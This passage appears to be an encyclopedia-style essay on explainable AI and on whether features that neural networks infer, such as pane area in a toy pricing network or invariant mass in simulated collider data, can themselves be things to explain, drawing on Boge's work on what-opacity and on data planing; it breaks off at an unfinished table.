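# Features Inferred by Neural Networks as the Thing to Be Explained in Explainable AI

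## What an explanation of a neural network explains

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of computer science that develops methods for making machine-learning systems understandable to people. Most of these methods concern neural networks, which learn a task from examples and work internally through a great many numbers that nobody chose by hand. One method might mark the regions of an X-ray that most influenced a network's diagnosis. Another might replace the network with a short list of rules that gives nearly the same answers. In each case someone has already decided what to explain, whether a single diagnosis or the network's behaviour in general. But in producing its answers, a network may also come to rely on some property of the data that nobody entered, and perhaps nobody knew about, and one could ask for an explanation of that property instead.

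Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum (plural explananda) and what explains it the explanans. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, illustrate the pair with a flagpole. The length of its shadow is the explanandum. The explanans consists of the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the trigonometry that connects them. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The height of the pole can also be calculated from the length of the shadow, but few people would accept that the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Which fact is the explanandum therefore depends on the question someone asks, and a correct derivation does not settle it. A fact that answers one question can also be the explanandum of another, as when the height of the pole explains the shadow but is itself explained by the town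 council's budget.

XAI researchers have adopted this vocabulary with a small change. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate XAI methods, uses "explanation" only for the process that leads from explanandum to explanans. In its example, a network classifies an image, an algorithm computes a heatmap of the regions that mattered, and the heatmap is the explanans.

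### A small network

Suppose a glazier charges one pound per square foot of glass plus five pounds for cutting, and trains a network on old invoices to predict the price of a pane from its width and height. Width and height are the input and the price is the output. Between them sit hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that input. The output is a weighted sum of the activations plus another constant. With one layer of hidden units, the whole network amounts to two formulas:

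*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)  and  *y* = *v* · *h* + *c*

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *h* is the list of activations, σ is the non-linear function, *y* is the output, and *W*, *b*, *v* and *c* are the weights and constants. Deep networks stack many such layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as input.

A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the predicted prices with the invoices and nudging every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The network is never given the area.

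Suppose the trained network has two hidden units and its non-linear function is squaring, which keeps the arithmetic exact (real networks mostly use other functions). Unit A squares the sum of the width and height, and unit B squares their difference. A quarter of A minus a quarter of B equals the area, and the output adds five to this to give the price. The activations are 64 and 16 for a pane 2 feet wide and 6 feet high, and 49 and 1 for a pane of 3 by 4 feet. Both pairs give an area of 12 and a price of £17.

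### Candidates for the explanandum

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez recognises two possible explananda. Local methods explain a single prediction, usually by finding the parts of the input that made a difference to it. Global methods explain the entire model, by which Páez means the function that the trained network performs. They usually do this with a simpler model whose outputs approximate the network's. For the glazier, a local method would answer "why £17 for this pane?" and a global method would answer "how does the network price panes in general?"

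*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists the model's prediction, the predicted target, and an intermediate element of the model as things to be explained. The prediction and the target are easy to confuse because they mostly agree in a good network. If a network correctly predicts that a glazier charges £17, its weights and activations explain the prediction, but explaining the glazier's price requires facts about the glass trade.

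An intermediate element is something between input and output, such as a hidden unit, and one might ask what that unit responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines units broadly to include single neurons, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Freiesleben and König also list intermediate elements among the explanantia (the things that do the explaining), along with the inputs and the data set, so on their account the same hidden unit can be explained or used to explain something else.

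Schuster and Boge add two more candidates. They quote the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who says the real goal may be to explore the structure of the data, whether or not this sheds light on the model. They conclude that valid explananda include the network, structures in the input data, "or even features inferred from these". A structure in the glazier's data might be that the tall panes on the invoices are mostly narrow, and an inferred feature would be area. Schuster and Boge assert that inferred features qualify in a single clause, without an argument or an example, and cite a 2022 paper by Boge alone. Their own paper is about when to trust an explanation.

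The clause seems to add something to the list, because area does not seem to fit under either intermediate elements or structure in the data. Area is not a hidden unit, since neither A nor B tracks it alone, and a second training run might divide the computation differently. Páez recalls the textbook point that many settings of the weights give equivalent networks, for instance when two hidden units are swapped, and all of those networks would still price by area. Nor is area simply a structure in the data. The invoices determine each pane's perimeter, diagonal and ratio of sides as well as its area, but the network's prices depend only on area. An inferred feature is therefore a property of the input that is not itself one of the input's entries and that the network has come to compute or exploit. Identifying it requires both the data and the network.

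### Three things called a feature

In most of XAI, a feature is an entry of the input, such as a pixel, a measured momentum, or the width of a pane. An inferred feature is a property computed from those entries. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of networks, "feature" often means the hidden unit, or combination of hidden units, that represents such a property.

Authors switch between these uses of "feature" without much warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, refers to "input features" when discussing XAI methods that score pixels and words. A few pages later, it defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects the network's behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists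 four internal objects called features: neurons, directions, the elements that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour). It contrasts all four with the hidden factors in the world that causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, assumes generated the data.

In the glazier's network, each pane produces a pair of activations, such as (64, 16), which one can plot as a point on paper. Moving the point so that A rises and B falls by the same amount increases the area it represents, so this is the direction that encodes area. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) has separate terms for the pattern in the input, the direction that encodes it, and the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. For this pane, these would be area, the direction just described, and 12.

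Half the sum of the same two activations is the square of the pane's diagonal, 40 for the first pane and 25 for the second. This value doesn't affect the price, which depends only on the difference between A and B. More generally, according to *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), a network can represent a characteristic of its input that never influences the final output. Anyone who finds a property in a network's activations still has to show that the output depends on it.

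### What attribution scores leave out

The best-known XAI methods produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on sampled inputs close to the one being explained, and uses the model's coefficients as scores. SHAP is based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when the feature's actual value replaces a reference value, averaged over every order in which the features could be replaced one at a time.

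Applied to the two panes, the scores come out as follows (width first, then height).

| | 2 × 6 feet | 3 × 4 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 12 | 12 |
| Predicted price | £17 | £17 |
| Gradient | 6, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Gradient times input | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| Shapley values, reference pane of size zero | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Shapley values, reference pane of 2 × 2 feet | 0, 8 | 3, 5 |

The gradients differ between the panes because another foot of width adds 6 square feet to the first pane and 4 to the second, while another foot of height adds 2 to the first and 3 to the second. LIME gives about the same numbers if its samples are close enough to the pane. Both methods therefore give the two predictions different explanations, the first mostly about width and the second split more evenly between width and height, although the network gets £17 from the same area, 12 square feet, for both panes.

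Other scores agree across the panes. Multiplying each gradient by the input gives 12 and 12 in both cases, and Shapley values are 6 and 6 if the reference is a pane of zero size. With a reference pane two feet square, the Shapley values no longer match. Even where the scores match, they do not show that area is what matters. A network that priced panes at one pound per foot of width plus height, with five pounds added for cutting, would give the same Shapley values of 6 and 6 for a pane six feet square.

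None of these scores is mistaken. Freiesleben and König argue that an explanation has to be simpler than the model, so it will always be faithful to some aspects of the model and leave out others. Attribution methods divide the credit among the entries of the input. Area is not an entry, so it gets no score. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that such scores identify the influential parts of an input but may not show what the network does with them.

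### Area as explanans and as explanandum

We can use the area to explain the price by saying that the network predicted £17 because the area was 12 square feet. Here the prediction is the explanandum and the inferred feature is the explanans. This explanation is better than any row of scores in the table because it applies to both panes and lets us anticipate the network's prediction for a third.

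In its other, less familiar role, the feature is itself the explanandum. More exactly, the explanandum is the fact that this network prices panes by area. One difficulty is that *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) requires an explanandum to be an undisputed fact, and its examples can be looked up or calculated, such as the value of a parameter or a gradient. That a network prices by area is a finding that could be wrong, so someone has to establish it before anyone can explain it.

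The fact that this network prices by area is also general, since it holds for every pane. Páez points out that most philosophical theories of explanation deal with individual facts and events, whereas a trained model, which covers indefinitely many inputs, is more like a law of nature. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper set out the classical theory, admitted that they had no solution for the explanation of laws, and explaining a general fact about a network raises the same problem.

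In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) holds that to explain a fact about a network is to show what it depends on, meaning that the fact would have been different if something else had been different. General facts about a network can depend on things in this sense, just as single predictions can. If that is right, an inferred feature can be something to explain, but "explain the feature" could still mean answering any of three questions.

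**What is the feature?** Area is one possible description of what the glazier's network responds to. A 2-by-6-foot pane and a 3-by-4-foot pane have the same area but different perimeters (16 and 14 feet), so their equal prices are evidence against the network using perimeter. Two panes cannot rule out every alternative, and a wider range of panes would make the description more secure. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may represent concepts that, unlike area, people have no words for. Even a correct description of such a concept may be hard to state. Boge distinguishes ignorance of what a network has learned (what-opacity) from ignorance of how it learns.

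**Why did the network come to use it?** Buijsman distinguishes between why a network gives a particular output for a particular input and why it computes one function rather than another. The training data, the learning procedure and the design of the network explain the latter. If every pane on the invoices had been four feet high, width alone would have predicted the price perfectly, and nothing in training would have favoured using area over width. Buijsman's own example is facial recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. Their training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and a more representative data set reduced the gap significantly.

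**Why is the feature associated with the outcome in the world?** Larger panes cost more because the glazier pays for glass by the square foot. That reason is not in the network's weights or training history. Suppose the invoices had come from two shops, and the more expensive one was in a district of tall windows. A network trained on them might predict higher prices for tall panes than their area warrants, and it would often be right. Height would then cause the higher prediction but not the higher price. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a standing risk that XAI methods correctly identify what is causal inside the model but wrongly imply that it is causal in the world. Someone would have to investigate the shops to find out why tall panes cost more, and might find that the reason is the higher rent in that district.

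## Boge's argument that what a network has learned is a separate question

Schuster and Boge cite Boge's 2022 paper for their clause about inferred features, but there Boge addresses a slightly different question: whether scientists who make discoveries with deep networks can also come to understand what they have discovered. He argues that a trained network explains nothing by itself, and that what it has learned is a separate question from how it learned it. If he is right about the second point, one can at least investigate an inferred feature in its own right, but showing that one can also explain it takes further argument.

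### Numbers without assigned meanings

The symbols in most mathematical models in science have meanings. In the equation for an object that bobs on a spring and slowly comes to rest, one symbol stands for the object's position, another for the friction and another for the frequency. A chemist can use the same equation for a concentration that rises and falls, and every symbol then stands for something else. Boge contrasts this with a small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The inputs might stand for sentences that are true or false, or for diodes that are on or off, and the meaning of the output changes to match. The weights have no meaning in either case, because a training algorithm only adjusted them until the outputs were correct.

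The glazier's pricing rule is an ordinary model, since the pound per square foot and the five pounds for cutting both refer to something in the shop. The network instead combines the activations of units A and B, which correspond to nothing in the shop. Boge accepts that people can sometimes find meanings for units afterwards, as when a unit in an image network turns out to respond to edges, but the network predicts just as well if nobody does. He calls such models instrumental, meaning that they are devoid of content.

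An unrealistic model can still have content. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled racial segregation with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, where a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The rule for moving coins represents people's preferences about their neighbours, so the model can at least suggest how segregation might arise without institutional racism.

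Boge thinks researchers have to take three steps for a network to help anyone understand the world. They must settle what the inputs and outputs mean before training, work out what the trained network represents, and use background knowledge to connect this to some mechanism. In a search for a new particle, for example, the inputs are measured energies and momenta, and the output separates "signal" from "background". Physicists can show that a network trained this way approximates a ratio of likelihoods. An excess of signal then counts as evidence for the particle only because physicists have a theory of how such a particle would decay, so most of the physics comes from outside the network.

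### How it learned and what it learned

Boge borrows his definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque to someone who does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Here the process is training, and how-opacity is ignorance of how training changes the network's function in response to the data. Boge considers this fairly harmless and much like the opacity of a large computer simulation, whose individual steps nobody can follow. For example, someone can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing whether it was run on a computer or a tabletop.

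What-opacity is ignorance of what in the data a network has learned to exploit. Boge sees no counterpart to it in simulations. The programmers of a climate simulation start from a description of the climate, so the program contains whatever makes the starting values lead to the results. A network's designers start from a description of the data, and training then finds whatever connects the inputs to the outputs.

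One of Boge's two main examples comes from particle physics, where networks seem to have inferred particle masses from lower-level measurements. The other concerns proteins, which are folded chains of amino acids. Andrew Senior and colleagues at DeepMind, who built the first AlphaFold, trained a network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids in the folded chain. To find out what the network relied on, they used integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. For pairs in direct contact, the highest-scoring input pairs all lay within or between the secondary structures (local coils and sheets) containing the two amino acids. Senior and colleagues concluded that the network makes intermediate predictions before it predicts distances, and Boge infers that it uses information about these structures.

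This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each score is for a pair of amino acids, not for a coil or sheet. The people who recognised coils and sheets in the pattern already knew where these structures were. A network that mostly relied on nearby parts of the chain might produce some of the same pattern, because neighbouring amino acids often belong to the same structure.

### Whether the two questions are independent

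Boge argues that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. By his criterion, two kinds of opacity are independent if researchers can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. He then offers one study for each kind.

For how-opacity, he uses a 2017 study by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby. They measured the mutual information between a hidden layer *h* and the input *x*, which is the amount by which knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *x*:

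*I*(*h*; *x*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *h*)

Here *H*(*x*) is the uncertainty about *x* in bits, and *H*(*x* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. They measured *I*(*h*; *y*) for the desired output *y* in the same way. The two quantities are the axes of what they called the information plane, and each layer traces a path across it during training. Suppose there are 16 equally likely inputs, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. A layer that preserves everything carries 4 bits about the input and 1 bit about the answer. The most compressed layer that still gives the right answer carries 1 bit about each.

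Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that layers first gained information about the answer and then lost information about the input. Their inputs were patterns of dots on a sphere, which could stand in for many other tasks. Andrew Saxe and colleagues later found that the result depends heavily on which non-linear function the network uses. Boge does not think this matters for his purpose, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were still studying how networks learn and never needed to say what the data were about.

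For what-opacity, Boge uses data planing, in which physicists erase one physical quantity from the data and test whether a network can still classify collisions. The variables here are physical quantities and overall performance, and none refers to layers or weights.

The two studies have different variables, but that may not be enough to make their questions separate. Someone can find out whether a kettle is boiling by reading a thermometer or by listening to it. Temperature and sound are different variables, but here they are used to answer the same question. Boge's criterion also requires the variables to refer to distinct features of the process, which may exclude the kettle example. But then one has to know that the features are distinct before applying the criterion, which was supposed to establish that.

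A better test is whether the answer to one question can change while the answer to the other stays the same. In the glazier's case, a second training run could distribute the computation differently among the hidden units and still yield area, while the same procedure could yield width if every pane on the invoices were four feet high. This test is close to Boge's own picture of opacity as a function of two variables, and it supports his conclusion without depending on which methods exist.

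Neither study addresses a third question, which is how the trained network gets from the width and height to the price. This question falls on one side of the main distinction drawn by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, between not knowing why a trained network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing how the training data produced its weights. He finds Boge's definitions very informal and doubts that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, since people say similar things about other learning algorithms. In his view, a trained model is hard to follow because of its size. A small decision tree stays clear even if one of its branches tests a compound quantity, such as a mass calculated from volume and density.

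Boge's remarks in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* imply that size is not the whole difficulty. He writes that even in a small network that one could inspect completely, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute. The glazier's network has only nine weights and constants, and school algebra shows that it multiplies its inputs and adds five. However, someone who had the inputs as two unlabelled columns of numbers would learn only that the network multiplies them. To find out that it uses area, they would also need to know that the columns are widths and heights.

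Boge's claim that what-opacity is unique to AI systems is weaker. It is plausible if the comparison is with simulations, but a large collection of decision trees trained on the glazier's invoices could also learn to use area, and one could ask the same question about what it had learned. Whether a feature can be an explanandum does not depend on deep networks being the only systems that infer features.

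### Describing a feature and explaining it

Explanations usually answer why-questions. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, adopts the common view that explaining why something is so helps us understand why. What-opacity, however, ends when someone can say what the network uses, and an answer like "it uses area" sounds like a description. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, insists that explaining differs from describing. For instance, fitting a bell curve to people's heights does not explain why they are distributed that way.

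A case from medicine suggests that this contrast is less sharp. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, recount how the naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure scurvy. The British navy issued lemons to its sailors, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. In 1933, Albert Szent-Györgyi and Norman Haworth identified the active ingredient as vitamin C. This explained *what* in the lemons worked and also *why* boiled juice did not. Only later research on collagen, a protein that the body needs vitamin C to make, explained why vitamin C prevents scurvy.

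The same is true of "the network uses area." It explains why panes of different shapes can get the same price, but not why the network uses area or why area goes with price in the world. For those questions, it only states the fact that needs explaining. The objection is therefore right that identifying a feature does not explain it. But explaining the feature may still be possible, and identifying it lets us ask for an explanation. Boge's 2022 argument mostly concerns identification, so it falls some way short of what Schuster and Boge need. They can conclude from it that there is a separate fact to find out, but they would have to show elsewhere what explaining that fact involves.

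Boge and Mosig distinguish narrow from broad XAI. Narrow XAI explains the model itself, while broad XAI also covers the patterns in the data that the model exploits and the processes in the world that produce them. They count the information-plane study as narrow only and data planing as broad only. Most familiar methods, including LIME, saliency maps and Shapley values, can serve either purpose. If a researcher runs LIME on cases that are already well understood, the scores help to explain the model. If the model is a reliable predictor in a poorly understood field, the same scores may point to a pattern in the data, and that pattern may point to a mechanism.

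Boge and Mosig claim only that XAI outputs can *facilitate* explanations of the world. The outputs are not typically explanations themselves and cannot provide one on their own. An XAI method produces something people can interpret, such as a heatmap or a list of features. Researchers combine this with their knowledge of the field to form an explanatory hypothesis, which Boge and Mosig think they should then test. Boge and Mosig add that this need for background knowledge sets XAI apart only in degree, because every scientific model needs some interpretation before it helps anyone understand anything.

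In this scheme the inferred feature is an intermediate step. The XAI method reveals it, but the eventual explanandum is the real-world reason for the model's success. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge says that the proximate aim of XAI is to explain some aspect of a model, while the ultimate aim in science is to understand the phenomenon. One route he describes is to use XAI to find the relevant variables and then build a separate, explanatory model that matches the network's predictions. A feature can still be an explanandum along the way, but few scientists would want to stop at explaining it.

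### In what sense the feature exists

Boge writes of features that networks discover for themselves, but he also denies that a network literally contains a model of its subject. These claims appear to be in tension, since one might wonder what a network discovers if it contains no such model. A reviewer of the 2022 paper suggested that a trained network might have developed an internal model of the patterns in its data. Boge replied that models are tools used by conscious agents, and that he doubts networks are agents of this kind. In his view, an internal model does not exist unless a scientist constructs it, and to speak of one is a metaphor for the fact that interpreting the network can suggest new models to people.

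The tension eases once one separates the feature from a representation of it. Area is a property that panes of glass had before anyone trained a network. The claim that the network *uses* area describes how its outputs depend on its inputs, and it can be true even if nothing inside the network represents area to anyone. Boge's later notion of a functional concept proxy, something that functions as a concept on certain tasks without being one, fits this reading.

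An example from Beisbart also supports Boge's argument. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. They had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, so Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out". He also notes that some variables in the network matched the values of the gravitational forces, but that only people identified them as forces.

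Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues by contrast that deep networks can contain internal models full enough to count as understanding. He requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to its target through stable bridge principles and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current systems often meet these conditions but usually fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their internal symbols do not correspond to the parts of the target. The glazier's network would probably be an example, since neither unit A nor unit B corresponds to width, height or area.

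If Freeborn is right, researchers could look for the feature inside the network as well as in its behaviour, and ask how the network encodes it. On Boge's view, that question is at best about what people can read into the activations. But the network's dependence on area needs explaining on either view, so researchers can treat the feature as an explanandum without settling this dispute.

### How much of the network one has to understand

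Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through networks is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Suppose a climate model has to calculate factorials (products such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). There are several ways to program this, and a climate scientist does not need to know which one the model uses. But Schelling's model could not explain actual segregation until there was evidence that people's preferences influence where they move.

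Sullivan's main example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people and tested on 78 conditions. She argues that the network shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records, and that nobody needs to examine its weights to see this. It does not show why a particular patient developed schizophrenia, which she attributes to missing evidence about how the indicators in the records relate to the disease.

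Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that networks are not like factorials, because anyone can define a factorial in a line but nobody can write down the function that a large network computes. Even small black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, which is far too many to go through. They conclude that explanatory understanding requires knowing which features the network picks up on and how it combines them, since otherwise its success might rest on accidental correlations. They grant Sullivan a weaker kind of understanding, called objectual, which means grasping connections within a subject without necessarily being able to say why things happen.

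Boge and Mosig think the protein-folding network AlphaFold2 counts against Sullivan's view. AlphaFold2 learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, so it is closely linked to a great deal of good evidence, and it predicts the shapes of proteins very well. Yet it does not explain why proteins fold as they do. Sullivan could reply that the evidence links AlphaFold2 only to the finished shapes, so plenty of link uncertainty remains about the process of folding. That reply is reasonable, but it makes link uncertainty depend on which question someone asks, and reducing it for folding would probably require finding out what AlphaFold2 has learned.

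Boge and Mosig cite evidence from James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov that AlphaFold2 learned at least part of the physics that determines which shapes a protein can take. If its activations encode this physics, reading them out could narrow down the possible mechanisms of folding. They also cite Guo and colleagues, who took low AlphaFold2 confidence in part of a predicted structure as a sign that the part is flexible, and compared the confidence scores with how much each part moves in simulations. The scores turned out to carry information about movement, although AlphaFold2 predicts structure, not movement. But the simulations were needed to establish this, and any explanation of *why* a part is flexible would also come from them.

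Boge and Mosig agree with Räz and Beisbart that it matters which features a network picks up on, but deny that one has to know how the network works in general. For instance, data planing can show that a network relies on a particle's mass without showing how the network obtains or stores it.

Much of this disagreement depends on what one calls a feature. Area is itself a combination of width and height, so anyone who discovers that the glazier's network uses area has already discovered how it combines those two. But suppose a network trained on invoices from two shops uses both area and height. It might add a fixed surcharge for panes taller than six feet, or raise the price per square foot as panes get taller. Erasing each quantity in turn could show that both matter without showing how the network combines them. Räz and Beisbart are therefore right that explaining the prices requires knowing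 the combination, though Boge and Mosig are also right that one can establish that a network relies on a certain feature, and ask why, before knowing everything the network does with it.

### Whether the network must contain an explanation

Beisbart sets a stricter requirement in a 2025 paper. He asks when a scientist who has used a network to predict a thunderstorm also understands why the thunderstorm occurs. On his account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion states what is to be explained and which includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. Running the network supplies an argument of sorts. Its premises are that temperature and pressure have certain values and that the weather follows the function that the network computes, and its conclusion is that there will be a thunderstorm. But the second premise is not a known law and names no cause. If it broke down into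 assumptions that included a law or a cause, Beisbart would say that the network contains an explanation, but usually nobody knows whether it breaks down that way.

Beisbart thinks Boge's three steps are on the right track but incomplete. He finds it unclear what it means to establish what a network represents. He also argues that connecting what it represents to a mechanism is not enough, because the network might contain the explanatory information but make its predictions in some other way. He adds that the scientist must have good reason to accept the explanation and be able to reason with it, and that Boge says little about either requirement.

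His point about use applies to inferred features as well. The glazier's network encodes the diagonal of each pane but doesn't use it, so it would be a mistake to ask why the network prices by diagonal. The demand that the network contain an explanation is easier to resist, because Beisbart wants to explain something different, a single event that the network predicts. The training data and procedure explain why the network prices by area, and the glazier's costs explain why larger panes cost more. The network doesn't have to contain either explanation, as long as it uses the feature and someone can show that it does.

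### When discovery outruns understanding

Boge ends the 2022 paper with a warning about features that nobody recognises. He thinks that a gap between discovery and understanding is especially likely when four conditions hold together:

- scientists are exploring, with little theory to guide them;
- the network is unsupervised, meaning that it groups or compresses data without labels supplied by people;
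- it points to something nobody expected;
- understanding this would require a radical change of concepts.

Labels matter because they bring in some theory. If physicists train a network to separate a hypothetical particle from the background, they already know from the hypothesis what a positive result would mean. Without labels, they have no such guide. Marco Farina and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on simulated collisions. Collisions that it reconstructs badly are candidates for something new. The autoencoder still picked out the anomalies when its training data contained a few of them, so a similar network might one day flag real events that no theory describes.

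Physicists would first try to fit such events to existing theories, and might apply a familiar concept to something it does not describe. New concepts can take a long time to develop, and Michael Faraday needed about two decades to develop the idea of magnetic lines of force. Boge also argued in 2022 that networks could not put into words what they had found. This part of the argument is now somewhat weaker, because language models can draft descriptions of what a hidden unit responds to, although they too have to use words that people already use.

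Boge presents this as a possibility and gives no case where it has happened. In his main examples, researchers could recognise the feature when they found it because they either had simulated data they understood in advance or already knew the protein structures from experiments. He acknowledges the same limitation in the later paper on black boxes, noting that physicists have used well-understood benchmark data to test their methods for turning a network's findings into readable variables or formulas, and that new data might be significantly harder.

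## Physical quantities found by networks trained on physics data

Particle physicists have formulas for many of the quantities that a network might infer, and they can simulate millions of collisions in which they know exactly what happened. Their data is therefore good for testing whether a network has inferred a quantity it was not given. In most of these tests, researchers either remove the quantity and see whether performance drops, or look in the network's activations for something that matches it.

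### Invariant mass

Heavy particles produced at a collider decay almost at once, so the detectors record only the lighter particles they decay into. For each of these, physicists reconstruct the transverse momentum (the component at right angles to the beam), the azimuth φ (the angle around the beam) and the pseudorapidity η (a measure of the angle to the beam, equal to zero at right angles to it). Physicists use low-level quantities like these to construct high-level quantities, which are functions of them that theory suggests will be informative.

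The standard example is invariant mass. A decay conserves energy and momentum, so physicists can recover the mass of the original particle from its products. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, give the formula for a decay into two particles with energies *E*₁ and *E*₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂:

*m*² = (*E*₁ + *E*₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|²

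Electrons and muons are so light compared with their energies at a collider that one can treat them as massless. The formula then reduces to

*m*² = 2 · pT1 · pT2 · (cosh Δη − cos Δφ)

where pT1 and pT2 are the transverse momenta, and Δη and Δφ are the differences in pseudorapidity and azimuth. Suppose two particles each have a transverse momentum of 45 GeV (a unit physicists use for energy, momentum and mass alike) and fly apart back to back at right angles to the beam. Then Δη is 0 and Δφ is 180 degrees, so the bracket is 1 + 1 = 2. This gives *m*² = 2 × 45 × 45 × 2 = 8,100 and a mass of 90 GeV, close to the 91.19 GeV of the Z boson. A pair with transverse momenta of 90 and 45 GeV and an angle of 90 degrees between them also has a mass of 90 GeV, since the bracket is then 1. The two pairs look different in the detector, much as a 2-by-6 and a 3-by-4 pane look different on a glazier's invoice.

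The masses of pairs from Z bosons cluster narrowly around 91 GeV, while those of pairs from other processes spread over a wide range. A network that could calculate the mass from the momenta would therefore have a good way to tell them apart.

### Withholding the masses

Baldi and colleagues tested whether networks find physical quantities in data from 11 million simulated collisions. In the signal collisions, two gluons fuse into a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson of 425 GeV, which decays through a charged Higgs boson of 325 GeV and the known light Higgs boson into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. In the background collisions, a pair of top quarks decays into the same particles, so a classifier has to tell the two kinds of collision apart by how energy and momentum are distributed among the particles.

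They trained each classifier on three sets of inputs. The first contained 21 low-level quantities, mostly the momenta of the observed particles and of jets (the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce). The second contained seven invariant masses, calculated from the low-level quantities for different combinations of particles, and the third contained all 28 quantities. They scored the classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random signal event above a random background event. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

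| | 21 low-level quantities | 7 masses | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network (one hidden layer) | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network (five layers) | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Because the masses are functions of the low-level quantities, they add no information. A classifier that improves when it receives them must have failed to extract something useful from the momenta. The shallow network improved by 0.083 and the deep one by only 0.005, and Baldi and colleagues conclude that deep networks automatically discover the information in the high-level quantities. The number of parameters does not account for the difference, since a shallow network with slightly more parameters than the deep one still scored only 0.790 on the low-level data.

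It is less clear that the deep network discovered mass. It scored much better when given the momenta (0.880) than when given the seven masses (0.800), so it must have used information beyond the masses. The masses would also be redundant if the network had found another quantity carrying the same information.

Baldi and colleagues have more direct evidence. They set each network's threshold so that it rejected 90% of the background, then looked at the masses of the events that passed. A shallow network trained on the masses mostly kept events close to the values expected for the signal. The deep network was given only the momenta, but it also kept events near those values, along with others further away. They think it had probably found the same signal-rich region and some additional ways of excluding background. A network that calculated masses would be expected to produce this pattern,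 though one that calculated a close proxy for mass could produce a similar one.

They also trained networks to calculate the seven high-level quantities directly. A shallow network had a mean squared error of 0.0885, and a five-layer network had one of 0.0815. A shallow network can therefore approximate these masses almost as well as a deep one when trained to do so. It may do worse at classification because it has difficulty learning the masses from signal and background labels alone, or because it has no further layers to combine them.

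In a second task, the signal consisted of supersymmetric particles, and too many of the decay products escaped the detector for anyone to reconstruct the original masses. The best deep network scored 0.876 on low-level data and 0.879 with the physicists' high-level quantities added, while the shallow network scored 0.867 and 0.875. The advantage of depth nearly disappeared, which fits the idea that the deep network was inferring something like mass in the first task.

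*Learning Multivariate New Physics* (2019) reports a similar result for a network that compares a sample of collisions with a reference sample. The network received the momenta and angles of two muons but not their invariant mass, although the mass was essentially all that distinguished the hypothetical signals. Adding the mass as a sixth input did not substantially improve performance.

### Planing a quantity out of the data

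Adding the mass to the inputs can only produce small differences once a network is already good. Removing it could produce a large one, but the mass isn't an input that anyone can delete, and a network can recalculate it from the momenta at any time. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, get around this by making the mass useless instead. They call the procedure data planing, after the woodworking tool that smooths a surface. It works as follows:

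1. Choose a quantity, such as mass, and sort the signal events and the background events into bins by its value.
2. Give each event a weight inversely proportional to the number of events of its own class in its bin.
3. Train a new network on the weighted events and measure how far its score falls.
4. If the score is still above 0.5, choose another quantity and plane the data in both together.

Suppose there are 1,000 signal events and 1,000 background events in three mass bins.

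| | Low mass | Middle | High mass |
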